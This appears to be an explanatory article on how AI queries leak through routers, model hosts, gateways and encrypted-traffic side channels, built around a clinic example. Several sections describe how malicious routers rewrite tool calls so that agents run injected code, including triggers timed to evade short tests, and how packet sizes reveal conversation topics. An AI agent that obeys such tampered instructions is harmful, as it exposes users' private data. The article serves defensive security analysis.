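# Information leakage through untrusted intermediaries in AI systems, and the assumed strength of the adversary

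## Who stands between an AI system and the party it talks to

An intermediary is any party that carries, stores or processes a message between an AI system and the party at the other end. Leakage is anything new that an observer can infer about a secret from what it sees. Internet engineers have written about leakage through untrusted intermediaries for more than two decades. AI systems add to the problem because a question to a language model often passes through several companies, some of which handle the text itself.

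A party that sits between two others is usually authorised to be there. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guide for designers of Internet standards, distinguishes an eavesdropper, who listens without permission, from an intermediary, which is part of the communication system and has at least tacit permission. It uses "intermediary" somewhat narrowly (a company that receives and processes a message is a "recipient"), but it calls all authorised parties "observers" because each can collect and pass on the data it handles. Designers tend to assume that these parties are allowed to have the data. Cooper and colleagues thought that a privacy analysis must question this assumption, since attackers often break into authorised systems to get personal data.

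### A patient's question, hop by hop

Suppose a small clinic has a tablet in its waiting room with an assistant that uses a language model to answer patients' questions. Another company hosts the model, and the clinic reaches that host through a router, a service that forwards requests for many different models to the companies that run them. The tablet connects through the waiting room's open Wi-Fi, which has no password.

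A patient tells a clinic's AI assistant that she is eleven weeks pregnant and takes lithium, and asks whether she should stop taking it before she sees the doctor on Thursday. The assistant adds its standing instructions and, from her record, her age and current medicines, but not her name. It also attaches the clinic's account key, which the router uses to identify the customer to bill.

Before the tablet can send the question, it has to look up the router's numeric network address using a DNS server, the Internet's equivalent of a directory service. The DNS server gets the router's name, the time and the requester's address, but none of the question's text.

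The request then goes out by radio. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) points out that wireless networks broadcast on well-known frequencies, so anyone who can receive the signal can record it. Suppose a man across the room does so with his laptop. Web encryption hides the text from him, but he can count the bytes, see when they were sent and read the addresses on them. The clinic's Internet provider, one step further on, can do the same and also knows who holds the broadband contract.

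The text becomes readable at the router. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) describes such routers as proxies with access to the plain text of every request and reply in transit, and measures what some routers do with that access. The clinic's router now holds the question, the lines from the record, and the clinic's address and account. It forwards the text to the host under its own account. The host reads everything the patient wrote, but the request appears to come from the router, and the clinic's name does not appear unless the text reveals it.

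The model first returns a tool call, a structured instruction for the assistant to carry out, in this case a web search for "stopping lithium first trimester". The instruction travels back through the router to the tablet, which sends the query directly to a search company. The company receives those four words rather than the patient's question, but most people could reconstruct the question from them. It also receives the clinic's address and search account. The assistant then sends the whole conversation through the router again, with the search results added, and the answer comes back by the same route.

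| Party | Words | Size and timing | Sender's address | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop on the Wi-Fi | None | Yes | The tablet's local address | None |
| DNS server | Only the names looked up | Time of each lookup | The clinic's | None |
| Internet provider | None | Yes | The clinic's | The clinic's broadband contract |
| Router | Question, record lines, tool call, search results, answer | Yes | The clinic's | The clinic's |
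| Model host | The same as the router | Yes | The router's | The router's |
| Search company | Query and results | Yes | The clinic's | The clinic's search account |

The chain may be longer than the clinic knows, because nothing in this arrangement stops the router from buying its access through another reseller, which would then read the same text. The roles also change. When the tablet receives an instruction, it becomes the sender of a new message to a new party. Cooper and colleagues advised that each phase of such an exchange may need its own analysis. A clinic that examined only the path from tablet to model would miss the search company.

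### Where the encryption ends

The encryption here is TLS (Transport Layer Security), which protects ordinary web traffic. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, says its purpose is to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and forgery between a client and a server. In outline, the tablet and the router first exchange a few messages, called the handshake, from which both compute the same secret keys. The router presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties its name to a cryptographic key, and the tablet checks it. From then on, each side encrypts what it sends and attaches a value that reveals any alteration. The man with the laptop has all the packets, but he can't read them without the keys.

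TLS protects data between the two ends of a connection. The tablet's connection ends at the router, where software decrypts the request, finds out which model the clinic wants, replaces the clinic's account key with the router's own and opens a second TLS connection to the host. Even if both connections work perfectly, the question is held as plain text in the router's memory between them. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post about the paper by Liu and colleagues, Crosley (2026) likewise writes that the router terminates TLS and reads every request and response.

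Email has long had this property. Rescorla and Korver used it to explain the difference between channel security, which protects the connection, and object security, which protects the data sent over it. TLS protects mail as it travels between servers, but every server that relays the mail stores it unprotected. If the sender encrypts the message itself for the recipient, the relays cannot read its contents. The clinic has only channel security, on each of its two connections.

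A company can relay traffic without being able to read its contents, however. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues), a standard published in March 2026, describes two arrangements for a provider that stands in front of a website. In one, the provider ends the TLS connection itself. In the other, it relays the connection to the site behind it and sees only the unencrypted parts of the handshake. Whether the provider can read the traffic depends on where the keys are. AI routers use the first arrangement, partly for convenience. A router needs the name of the model and an account to bill, but it also receives the rest of the request, which may include a patient's medical history. Cooper and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks generally, where intermediaries often need only a little information to route a message but receive much more because end-to-end protection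 is hard to deploy, requires computation or conflicts with a business or legal requirement.

Even on the part of the path that TLS protects, an observer can still learn the network addresses at both ends and, from ordinary DNS lookups, the names of the services. The TLS handshake also normally exposes the server's name, which Rescorla and colleagues call perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted. Their extension encrypts the name where both sides support it. The observer can also see the sizes and times of the packets. So the man with the laptop can tell that the tablet contacted an AI router, then a search company, then the router again.

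### Content, metadata and identity

Three kinds of information can leak separately through an intermediary. Content is the text of the message. Metadata is everything else about it, such as sender, destination, size and time. Identity is the link between the message and a particular person.

The man with the laptop has metadata but no content. He may also learn the patient's identity by looking up to see who is holding the tablet. Some patients are harmed if he learns only that they communicated, which Cooper and colleagues count among the things an observer might want to know. They define traffic analysis as inference from the presence, amount, direction, timing and size of messages, and it works even when the traffic is encrypted.

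The model host is in nearly the opposite position, since it has the full content but does not know who sent it. The patient is part of an anonymity set, the group of people who could have sent the message as far as the observer can tell. The size of that group depends on what the observer already knows. To a technician at the host who knows nothing more, she could be any pregnant woman on lithium who sends questions through the router. But the group may shrink to one person if the technician knows that their sister-in-law is eleven weeks pregnant, takes lithium and has an appointment on Thursday.

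Removing the name from the request is therefore a weaker measure than it looks, because the age, the medicines and the day of the appointment still went out with the clinic's question. Cooper and colleagues describe a parallel in Internet telephony, where an extension lets callers withhold their identity, so that the person called sees "Anonymous" in the caller field. Other fields of the same message may still carry personal data. The extension addresses only one field and one kind of disclosure, and they warn that an analysis of the whole system must look beyond it.

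### What a threat model has to state

A threat model describes what needs protection, from whom, and what that adversary knows, sees and can do. Rescorla and Korver ask that it specify the attacker's information, computing capability and control of the system. They want it both to identify the threats that matter and to rule others explicitly out of scope. Some threats have to be ruled out because nearly any system will fail against an attacker with enough determination and money.

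Their own model of the Internet assumes that the attacker controls almost the whole channel and can read, remove, change and forge packets, but that the machines at both ends are sound. This is a severe test for a connection between a browser and a bank. In the clinic, however, the router is one end of the tablet's connection, so the model treats it as trusted. This rules out an attack by the router, which can read the question even if TLS fully protects the channel.

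The secret and the observer's position are obvious parts of a threat model. The observer's prior, which is what it believed about the secret before it saw anything, is easier to forget. The example of the technician with the sister-in-law shows why a threat model needs it.

A description of the adversary should also state how it behaves. Network engineers distinguish passive attacks, in which the attacker only reads traffic, from active ones, in which the attacker also writes to the network. A router has to write to do its job, so cryptographers use different terms for parties inside a protocol. An honest-but-curious adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. A malicious one may also alter, drop or invent messages. An honest-but-curious router learns only what the clinic sends through it. A malicious router can change the tool call on its way back to the tablet;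 as Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains, the altered instruction keeps a valid format and the client runs it. Such a router could order the assistant to fetch the rest of the patient's file, so the leak is limited only by what the assistant has permission to open.

Collusion, in which two or more parties pool what each sees, can undo a separation that looked safe. The host knows the question but not the clinic, while the router knows both, so a host that gets the router's billing records can identify the clinic. The parties don't have to conspire, because a merger, a court order or a thief with both sets of logs has the same effect. Cooper and colleagues describe a website that requires no login but can still identify visitors by matching its logs against those of a site that does require one.

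Computing power matters for anyone who holds only encrypted data. Rescorla and Korver mention ciphers with 40-bit keys as an example of a risk that designers should disclose. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and a machine that tests a billion a second can try them all in under twenty minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same machine would need about 10²² years. The security of the packets in the waiting room rests on the assumption that the man with the laptop cannot try that many keys or find a shortcut. The router has the key, so it needs almost no computing power to read the packets.

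The last entries are how many messages the observer sees and for how long. One question about lithium reveals one thing, but a year of questions under a single account key would show the router what the clinic treats, when it is busy and perhaps which patients come back. Cooper and colleagues single out long-lived identifiers as the way observers link one exchange to the next. Time also increases the computing power an observer can use, because someone who stores encrypted packets today can attack them with the computers of twenty years from now.

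Published threat models for AI systems seldom specify every assumption about the adversary. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025), which studies the protocols AI agents use to exchange tasks, is more explicit than many. It assumes that some intermediaries are honest-but-curious and others malicious, lets the adversary intercept traffic, replay access tokens and fake metadata, and excludes physical access and full compromise of the model. This defines the adversary's position and behaviour fairly well, but it would leave out a technician with physical access to the host's machines, which a clinic might care about. Its threat model does not specify what the adversaries know beforehand, whether the curious intermediaries share what they see with the malicious ones, or how long any of them watch.

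### Two readings of the clinic's claim

Suppose the clinic puts up a notice saying, "Our assistant does not leak your questions." Whether this is true depends on entries the notice omits.

On one reading of the notice, the secret is the wording of the question and the adversary is the man with the laptop. He can record packets or tamper with them, but he has only an ordinary computer and no help from the router or the host. The notice is then true, provided that the tablet checks certificates properly and the encryption holds. If the secret is instead the topic of the question, the notice is less certain to be true, even against him, because the size and timing of packets can hint at the topic.

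On the other reading, the adversary is the router, and the notice is false even if that adversary is weak. An honest-but-curious router may have no prior knowledge, collude with no one, not try to break ciphers, and see only one message. It is then weaker than the man with the laptop in every respect except position, but it can still read the patient's question word for word.

Applying Rescorla and Korver's rule for Internet standards would have caught this. A standard must name the attacks that are out of scope, explain why they are excluded, and state which of the in-scope attacks succeed. If it relies on an underlying security protocol, it must also specify what protection that protocol provides. The clinic could keep its notice under this rule, with a second sentence telling patients that the router and the company hosting the model can read every question.

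## Routers, resellers and hosts that read the text

The clinic's router and the model host can both read the patient's question, but this doesn't show whether anyone at those companies keeps the question, sells it or loses it to a thief. In 2026, two groups of researchers each looked for evidence by planting secrets in requests and waiting to see whether strangers used them.

### What a router does with a request

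*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing such routers, describes how they work. The client sends a request in the format the model's provider expects, with a key that the router issued. The router checks the key, picks one of the provider accounts it holds, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It relays the reply as the model produces it and records how many tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) the customer used. Many routers also spread requests across their accounts and switch to another account when one fails.

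None of this requires the router to keep the text, though an operator who has to investigate a failed request or a disputed bill may find a copy convenient.

Routers are easy to set up. New API, a free software template for running one, has 1.25 million downloads according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), although that doesn't show how many copies are in use. *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a service at the disreputable end of the market. Poison Claude offers Anthropic's models at 5 to 15 percent of the official price, and its operator gets the tokens cheaply by pooling cloud accounts that come with free credit. Customers pay in cryptocurrency, receive a key and change a few settings so that their coding tool contacts Poison Claude instead of Anthropic. A misconfigured status page showed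 881 users.

Researchers at the security company Okta analysed the service and noted that its operator sees every prompt and could leak or sell the data. Some people use such resellers for privacy. They gain a little, because Anthropic sees the reseller's account instead of theirs, but they give the full text of their prompts to someone they don't know.

The account a router picks may belong to a second router, which may buy access from a third. The client cannot see this because it configured one address, holds one key, and has a connection that proves only the first router's identity. Nothing in the reply proves where the text came from. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that an agent therefore cannot tell whether it has received the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

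### Planted keys in 428 routers

Liu and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of malicious routers. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese marketplaces, and from shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities. They sent canaries through these routers. Canaries are unique fake secrets whose later use shows that someone read the message. They included keys to accounts at the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the private key to a wallet for the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

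Someone used the AWS keys sent through 17 of the routers, all of them free, and one router drained the wallet. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* counts these as 18 routers that abused credentials, or about 4 percent of the sample. The paper found no stolen AWS keys among the 28 paid routers, but even if those were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent.

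Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Two routers in the study had triggers that made them harder to catch. Help Net Security reports that one began tampering only after 50 requests, so a shorter trial would have found nothing wrong. The other tampered only in sessions where the agent ran commands without asking its user. Liu and colleagues also tested three defences that a client can install: a gate that blocks whatever its policy doesn't allow, a filter for abnormal replies and a log that nobody can rewrite. These may catch or record tampering, but the router still receives the request as plain text.

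Two further experiments concerned routers whose operators may have meant no harm. In the first, the researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where people share access to models. Strangers ran 100 million tokens through it, including more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At least one session contained several credentials. The people whose requests used the key had probably never heard of the researchers who controlled it.

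For the second experiment, the researchers set up poorly secured relays on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. The relays drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, and other people then built them into working routes. The traffic, about two billion tokens, included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without a person's approval. An honest router that buys capacity from such a relay can therefore pass its customers' text to an unknown party.

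### Two million prompts to the hosts

The second study extended the test to the companies that run the models. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, led the study, and Dragos published the results on 19 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty AWS accounts.

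Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, so any use of it pointed to a single prompt, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. To narrow down which company along the route had leaked it, he sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and compared the results. If strangers use the keys sent through one reseller, but never those sent to the same model through another, the first reseller is the likely source.

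Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* says that the team also mapped roughly 2,000 routes from nested error messages and image fetches. Both can reveal a hidden company. A router may pass on an error message in the wording of the service behind it, and a machine that downloads an image mentioned in a prompt exposes its own address. Hundreds of the routes included a system that the researchers could not identify.

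Moore's team found break-ins at three or more hosting companies. The earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and more passwords, and tried to add their own users so they could return. Tens of thousands of calls to AWS used the keys. The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so Moore inferred that the attackers were copying traffic where it entered the host's systems. Real customers' requests entered at the same point, and Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly copied those too.

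Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several sellers on a marketplace for model access could view and keep customers' prompts without a break-in, using the marketplace's standard logging functions. Moore concluded that some sellers had logged prompts and passed data to people who then used the planted credentials.

A third group of leaks led to a model developer that Moore later identified to Reuters as MiniMax, a Chinese company. Its systems opened links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. Many of those requests carried a flag against data collection or a flag for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. UA.News reports that the systems opened links from about two-thirds of flagged requests, so the flags gave no visible protection in these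 figures.

*Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, compares requests sent to MiniMax's own cloud with requests sent to other companies that ran its models on their own machines. Someone or something at a connection in Singapore repeatedly opened the links sent to MiniMax's cloud, two to three days after Dragos sent them. The links sent to the other companies stayed unopened, which suggests that the cause lay in MiniMax's servers rather than the model.

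MiniMax replied that a security system had collected links from messages and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. The company said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored addresses and had found no evidence of disclosure to third parties in the requests it examined. This would account for the regular visits from Singapore, but not obviously for a link that appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos also saw attempts to download private code mentioned in MiniMax requests, though it could not tell who made them or whether they succeeded. MiniMax did not address either finding in its statement.

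Even by MiniMax's own account, its system stored part of a message that the customer had asked it not to store. A private link can be as sensitive as a password, because anyone who has it may be able to open the linked document.

### OpenRouter's response

Much of this traffic came through OpenRouter, a large router that passes requests to a pool of outside providers. Three days after Dragos published, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and made 125 endpoints ineligible for zero data retention. An endpoint is one address at which a provider serves a model. OpenRouter had acted on some endpoints as a precaution. It said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems, that it had notified all potentially affected customers, and that it would run similar canary tests continuously and check network paths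 for undisclosed forwarding.

OpenRouter's announcement does not name the three providers, but it links to security notices from Together AI, Phala and Novita. Some news reports, including ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, identified these as the companies removed. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* states instead that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. The announcement supports the magazine's account, because it presents the list as notices received so far and adds that not every affected provider has posted one.

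The three notices also do not necessarily come from the three hosts that Dragos found breached. According to ENTER.CO's summary, they describe different kinds of failure. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential, which an outsider used to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Phala reported an intruder on a server. Novita reported a routing error rather than an intrusion. From 28 May to 11 November, the error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, so some text from customers who had chosen Novita as their host went to another company.

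Atlas Cloud, an American provider, had deliberately forwarded requests to MiniMax. It told Reuters that it had picked MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep customers' data from being processed in China. After the findings, it stopped forwarding requests and told customers who had used three of the models to treat any secrets they had sent as exposed.

### What a canary can and cannot show

It is hard to think of an innocent reason for someone to log in with a planted key and try to create new users. An opened link is weaker evidence because, as MiniMax's reply illustrates, a program may have opened it without anyone reading the message. It still proves that the link was kept somewhere outside the processing of the request.

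If nobody uses a canary, the researcher learns much less. Suppose a dishonest host copies a fraction *c* of the prompts it receives and tries out a fraction *u* of the secrets in them. If each prompt is an independent trial, the chance that at least one of *n* canaries raises an alarm is

1 − (1 − *cu*)ⁿ.

A host that copies one prompt in a hundred, and tries one in a hundred of the secrets it copies, sets off one canary in 10,000 on average. A customer who plants 1,000 canaries has a less than 10 percent chance of catching it. With 30,000 canaries the chance is about 95 percent, which is one reason to send millions of prompts.

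The independence assumption makes a test look more likely to catch a thief than it is. The late October thieves copied everything during a few short windows, and a test on any other day would have missed them no matter how many prompts it used. For some readers *u* is zero. A host that keeps prompts to train a model, or an employee who reads them out of curiosity, has no reason to log in to anyone's AWS account. The patient's question about lithium contains no login details, so a canary beside it would reveal a thief who wants passwords but might never reveal one who wants medical histories. Because the method is now well known, a careful thief can also avoid using suspicious keys.

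Both studies therefore give minimum counts for the companies they tested, and those companies' share of the market is hard to estimate. Coin Insider reports OpenRouter's claim that it handles 70 trillion tokens a month from more than 60 providers. At that rate, the two billion tokens that passed through Liu and colleagues' weak relays equal a little over a minute of OpenRouter's traffic. Dragos's prompts would equal about the same amount if they averaged a thousand tokens each.

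The choice of companies matters more than the volume. Liu and colleagues sampled cheap and free routers, where one would expect the worst behaviour, and no public register of routers exists from which to draw a random sample. Their 4 percent is not an estimate for a clinic that has a contract with a large, established router. Dragos's results are closer to that clinic's situation because they concern commercial hosts with published privacy policies. But we can't calculate a rate for the industry from three breached hosts, and Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* rightly cautions that the study does not show all AI providers disclose conversations.

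### Gateways and trackers

An organisation can avoid outside routers by running the routing software, called a gateway, on its own machines, but it then depends on whoever wrote the code. LiteLLM, a popular gateway, gets 92 million downloads a month, according to the Tech Trenches newsletter article *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*. Attackers planted malicious code in it twice in 2026. Accounts of the first attack, in March, differ. Tech Trenches says the attackers stole the token used to publish new versions, while Help Net Security describes a trick that makes an installer fetch the wrong package. Help Net Security also reports that the malicious code had access to every request and response that affected systems handled.

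The second attack came on 21 October. The malicious version stole credentials and, where the gateway had a database, copied the tables containing the keys to every model provider the gateway used. The attackers got in partly through a master key that someone had committed to a public code repository in May and nobody had revoked. Microsoft (2026) also included a compromised LiteLLM gateway in its case studies of attacks on AI infrastructure. If the clinic had replaced its router with such a gateway, it would have had one fewer company to trust, but an attacker who got into the gateway could have read the same text.

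Many web pages load scripts from advertising and analytics companies, and a script loaded in the ordinary way has the same access as the page's own code. On a page with a chatbot, it can read a question as the user types it and the answer as it appears. TLS does not prevent this because it only encrypts text in transit. Most trackers collect much less, typically the page's address and title and an identifier for the browser, but the title can reveal the topic of a conversation if the chatbot puts a summary there. The clinic's model host has the patient's question without her name, whereas an advertising company might use the identifier to connect the topic of a question to a browser it already knows from other sites.

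### What a promise is worth

A customer's usual protection against most of these readers is a contract or a published policy. There is a good case for relying on such promises, since they cost little, don't slow the model down and require no new software. They are also enforceable, because a customer can sue over a broken contract and regulators can act against companies that mislead the public about privacy. European data protection law requires a contract with any company that processes personal data on another's behalf, and that company must impose the same duties on its subcontractors.

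A promise to delete is also adequate if the provider is honest and competent. The provider reads the text while answering, then keeps nothing that a thief, a court or a future owner could find. The Together AI incident is an argument for such promises, because the outsider could not have downloaded the samples if the company had not stored them.

The first problem with relying on promises alone is that they don't bind attackers. In the largest breach, the thieves appear to have copied requests as they arrived, so even a host that deleted every prompt a second after answering would have lost them. Constantin quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

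A privacy promise also becomes less reliable as a request passes through more companies. According to Cybernews, Moore said that a privacy flag "only binds the first hop." A contract can require the first company to hold the next to the same terms, but the customer can rarely check that it did, and Novita's routing error shows that a provider may be mistaken about where requests go. A guest commentary for RUSI, the British security think tank, makes the same point about AI supply chains generally. Customers may not have the bargaining power or technical means to see what happens upstream, each supplier can reasonably reply that it is only one part of the chain, and regulators struggle to enforce rules across borders.

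Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the breach. OpenRouter acted within three days of Dragos's publication, which suggests that promises have some force once there is evidence. Before that, at least one breach had gone on since July without the host's knowledge. Some harm can't be undone by the time a breach is discovered. Although a company can replace a stolen key in minutes, the clinic can't make its patient's medical history private again.

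According to Cybernews and UA.News, Moore advises running models on one's own machines where possible. Failing that, he recommends buying directly from a major provider, or at least choosing the companies behind a router instead of accepting its default pool. He also suggests testing whether a privacy setting actually changes where requests go, planting one's own canaries, and filtering out credentials before sending a prompt. The filter recognises known keys by their format, and Network Security Magazine notes that it misses sensitive data that doesn't look like a key. It would therefore do little to protect the patient's question in the clinic's prompt.

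## What the size and timing of encrypted messages reveal

An eavesdropper with a laptop in a clinic's waiting room can see only the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets. Since 2024, several research groups have shown that this is often enough to guess the topic of a conversation with a language model.

### From tokens to packets

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and a long answer can take half a minute. Most services therefore stream the answer, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it, often in its own encrypted message. TLS hides the words but hardly disguises their length. With the ciphers that web traffic mostly uses, the encrypted size equals the original size plus a small constant (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025, *Whisper Leak*).

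Suppose the clinic's assistant answers "Do not stop taking lithium." and its model treats each word and the space before it as one token. If every message also carries 100 bytes of fixed data, the man records the sizes in the bottom row.

| Token | Do | not | stop | taking | lithium | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with the space | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Message size in bytes | 102 | 104 | 105 | 107 | 108 | 101 |

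He subtracts 100 from each size to get the length of every token. Some services repeat the whole answer so far in each message, which would make the sizes 102, 106, 111, 118, 126 and 127. He would then subtract 100 from the first size to get the first token's length, and get the other lengths from the differences between consecutive sizes.

The lengths don't uniquely determine the text. "Do not stop taking aspirin." and "Do not skip eating protein." both produce the same six numbers. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) calculated that a sentence with only two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has almost 800,000 grammatical completions, so they trained a language model to pick the most likely one.

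The method first splits the sequence into rough sentences. Tokens of length one help locate the breaks because they are almost certainly punctuation, since even the word "a" normally carries a space. One model then guesses the opening sentence, and a second guesses each later sentence using the previous guess as context. Both models were trained on a large public collection of GPT-4's answers, including its stock phrases.

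On 10,000 test answers, the method recovered 27 percent of opening sentences almost word for word and identified the topic of 53 percent. The rate of identifying the topic fell to 38 percent over whole answers and to 28 percent for opening sentences on topics unlike those in the training data. Opening sentences are the easiest part to recover because assistants begin many answers the same way.

The standard for getting the topic right was also lenient. Weiss and colleagues counted a guess as correct if its similarity score exceeded 0.5, the level at which most people surveyed thought a guess captured the original's content. One guess passed even though it said alcohol harmed sleep patterns when the original said liver function, which may be the detail a patient wants to keep private.

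The researchers notified the affected companies in February 2024. Most fixed their systems within a month, though four never replied. Cloudflare, which hosts models and relays web traffic, added text of random length to each message.

### When the model guesses ahead

Many hosts speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small, fast model (or a search through stored text) guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one step. Several tokens go out together if the guesses are right, but only one if they are wrong. Predictable text therefore arrives in bigger or faster bursts than surprising text.

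Carlini and Nasr (2024) measured the gaps between encrypted packets. According to McDonald and Bar Or, this allowed Carlini and Nasr to distinguish between prompts and, with an active attack, sometimes recover sensitive information. The gaps are a noisy signal, however, because a busy server or a crowded network changes them.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used packet sizes instead of timing. They recorded up to 30 answers to each of 50 medical questions and trained a classifier to recognise which question had produced a new recording. With the server more than 1,500 miles from the client, the classifier was right 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent for an imitation of Carlini and Nasr's timing method and 2 percent for random guessing.

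This attacker has a list of the exact questions, and the model's wording varies little from one answer to the next. When the wording varied more, accuracy fell to 24 percent. In tests of three other kinds of speculative decoding, the classifier's best accuracy on rephrased questions was 19 to 40 percent. That is still far above chance, and a patient would probably object to a stranger having a one-in-three chance of identifying her illness.

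Padding every token to the same length does not stop this leak, because the number of tokens in a packet still varies. Wei and colleagues could identify more than half of the questions even with this padding.

### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested a narrower attack that is better suited to surveillance. The attacker tries to detect only whether a conversation is about one chosen topic. He may work for an Internet provider or a government, or share the user's Wi-Fi, and he records traffic without altering it.

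The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and had a language model write 100 questions about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each question to a model 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each sent once. Extra spaces in random places kept the provider from reusing a stored answer. They held back 20 of the 100 questions for testing, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising a question it had seen. They repeated the procedure for 28 models and trained separate classifiers for each.

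The three kinds of classifier were LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network for sequences; and a version of the language model BERT adapted to process packet sizes and the time gaps between packets as if they were words. Each ran on sizes alone, gaps alone, and both together.

Recall and precision measure how well such a classifier works. Recall is the share of conversations on the topic that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic. A classifier with a strict threshold flags few conversations, but most of those it flags are on the topic. The researchers' main score, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and they put random guessing at 50 percent.

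For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent. The paper's text puts all 17 above 98 percent, but its table shows four of them slightly lower. The lowest score was 71 percent, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Classifiers that used only message sizes usually did about as well as those that also used the time gaps between messages, while those that used only the gaps mostly scored between 50 and 80 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent an estimated 55 tokens per message, which hides individual words completely, but the best classifier still scored 83.5 percent.

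A determined attacker could probably do better. In a larger experiment with 121,111 recorded conversations, the scores kept rising as the training data grew.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had deployed fixes by August, followed by Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Microsoft describes OpenAI's fix as an extra field called "obfuscation", which adds random text of varying length to each message. Microsoft copied it, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Other providers declined to act or had not replied by November 2025. All the scores above predate the fixes, so they don't measure how much those four companies' services leak now.

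### False alarms at ten thousand to one

A real observer would meet the chosen topic much less often than these classifiers did. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a stream with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. If a classifier catches a share *r* of the conversations on the topic and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000 *f*).

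A classifier that catches half of its targets (*r* = 0.5) and wrongly flags one in 10,000 unrelated conversations has a precision of about 33 percent, so about two of every three conversations it flags are unrelated to the topic. To reach 98 percent precision, it can wrongly flag only one unrelated conversation in a million.

In the projection, precision was 100 percent for 17 models at 20 percent recall, and stayed there for eight at 50 percent recall. Microsoft's summary was that nearly every flagged conversation was on the topic, with "no false alarms".

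The experiment was too small to support that summary. At 50 percent recall, precision for four models drops from 100 percent to exactly 10.5 percent, which is what one false alarm in about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce. Since 2,340 is a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions, the test set probably contained about that many, and a single false alarm caused the entire drop. Even a classifier with no false alarms in 2,340 conversations could have an actual false-alarm rate as high as one in 780, at 95 percent confidence. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic, its precision would then be about 4 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million unrelated conversations without a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or call the figures extrapolations and advise reading them conservatively.

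Some observers face a lower ratio than ten thousand to one. In the waiting room of a clinic for pregnant women, perhaps one question in a hundred concerns the drug that interests the man with the laptop. A classifier with *r* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.001 would have a precision of about 83 percent there, compared with less than 5 percent at ten thousand to one. An observer can also improve the odds by watching the same person over many conversations. Even at the lower precision, a police force hunting dissidents may be willing to search twenty homes to find one dissident.

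The laboratory conditions made the attack easier in other ways. The attacker chose the topic in advance, and all 100 questions asked roughly the same thing, whether money laundering is legal. The comparison questions were a random sample from Quora, so few can have been on similar topics, such as whether tax evasion is a crime. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the size and timing patterns of short legal answers in general. Each classifier also handled only one model, and every recording contained a single question and answer. Real traffic mixes models, apps and long conversations, which would make some of the attacker's work harder, although long conversations may also reveal more.

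### Apps that undo their provider's padding

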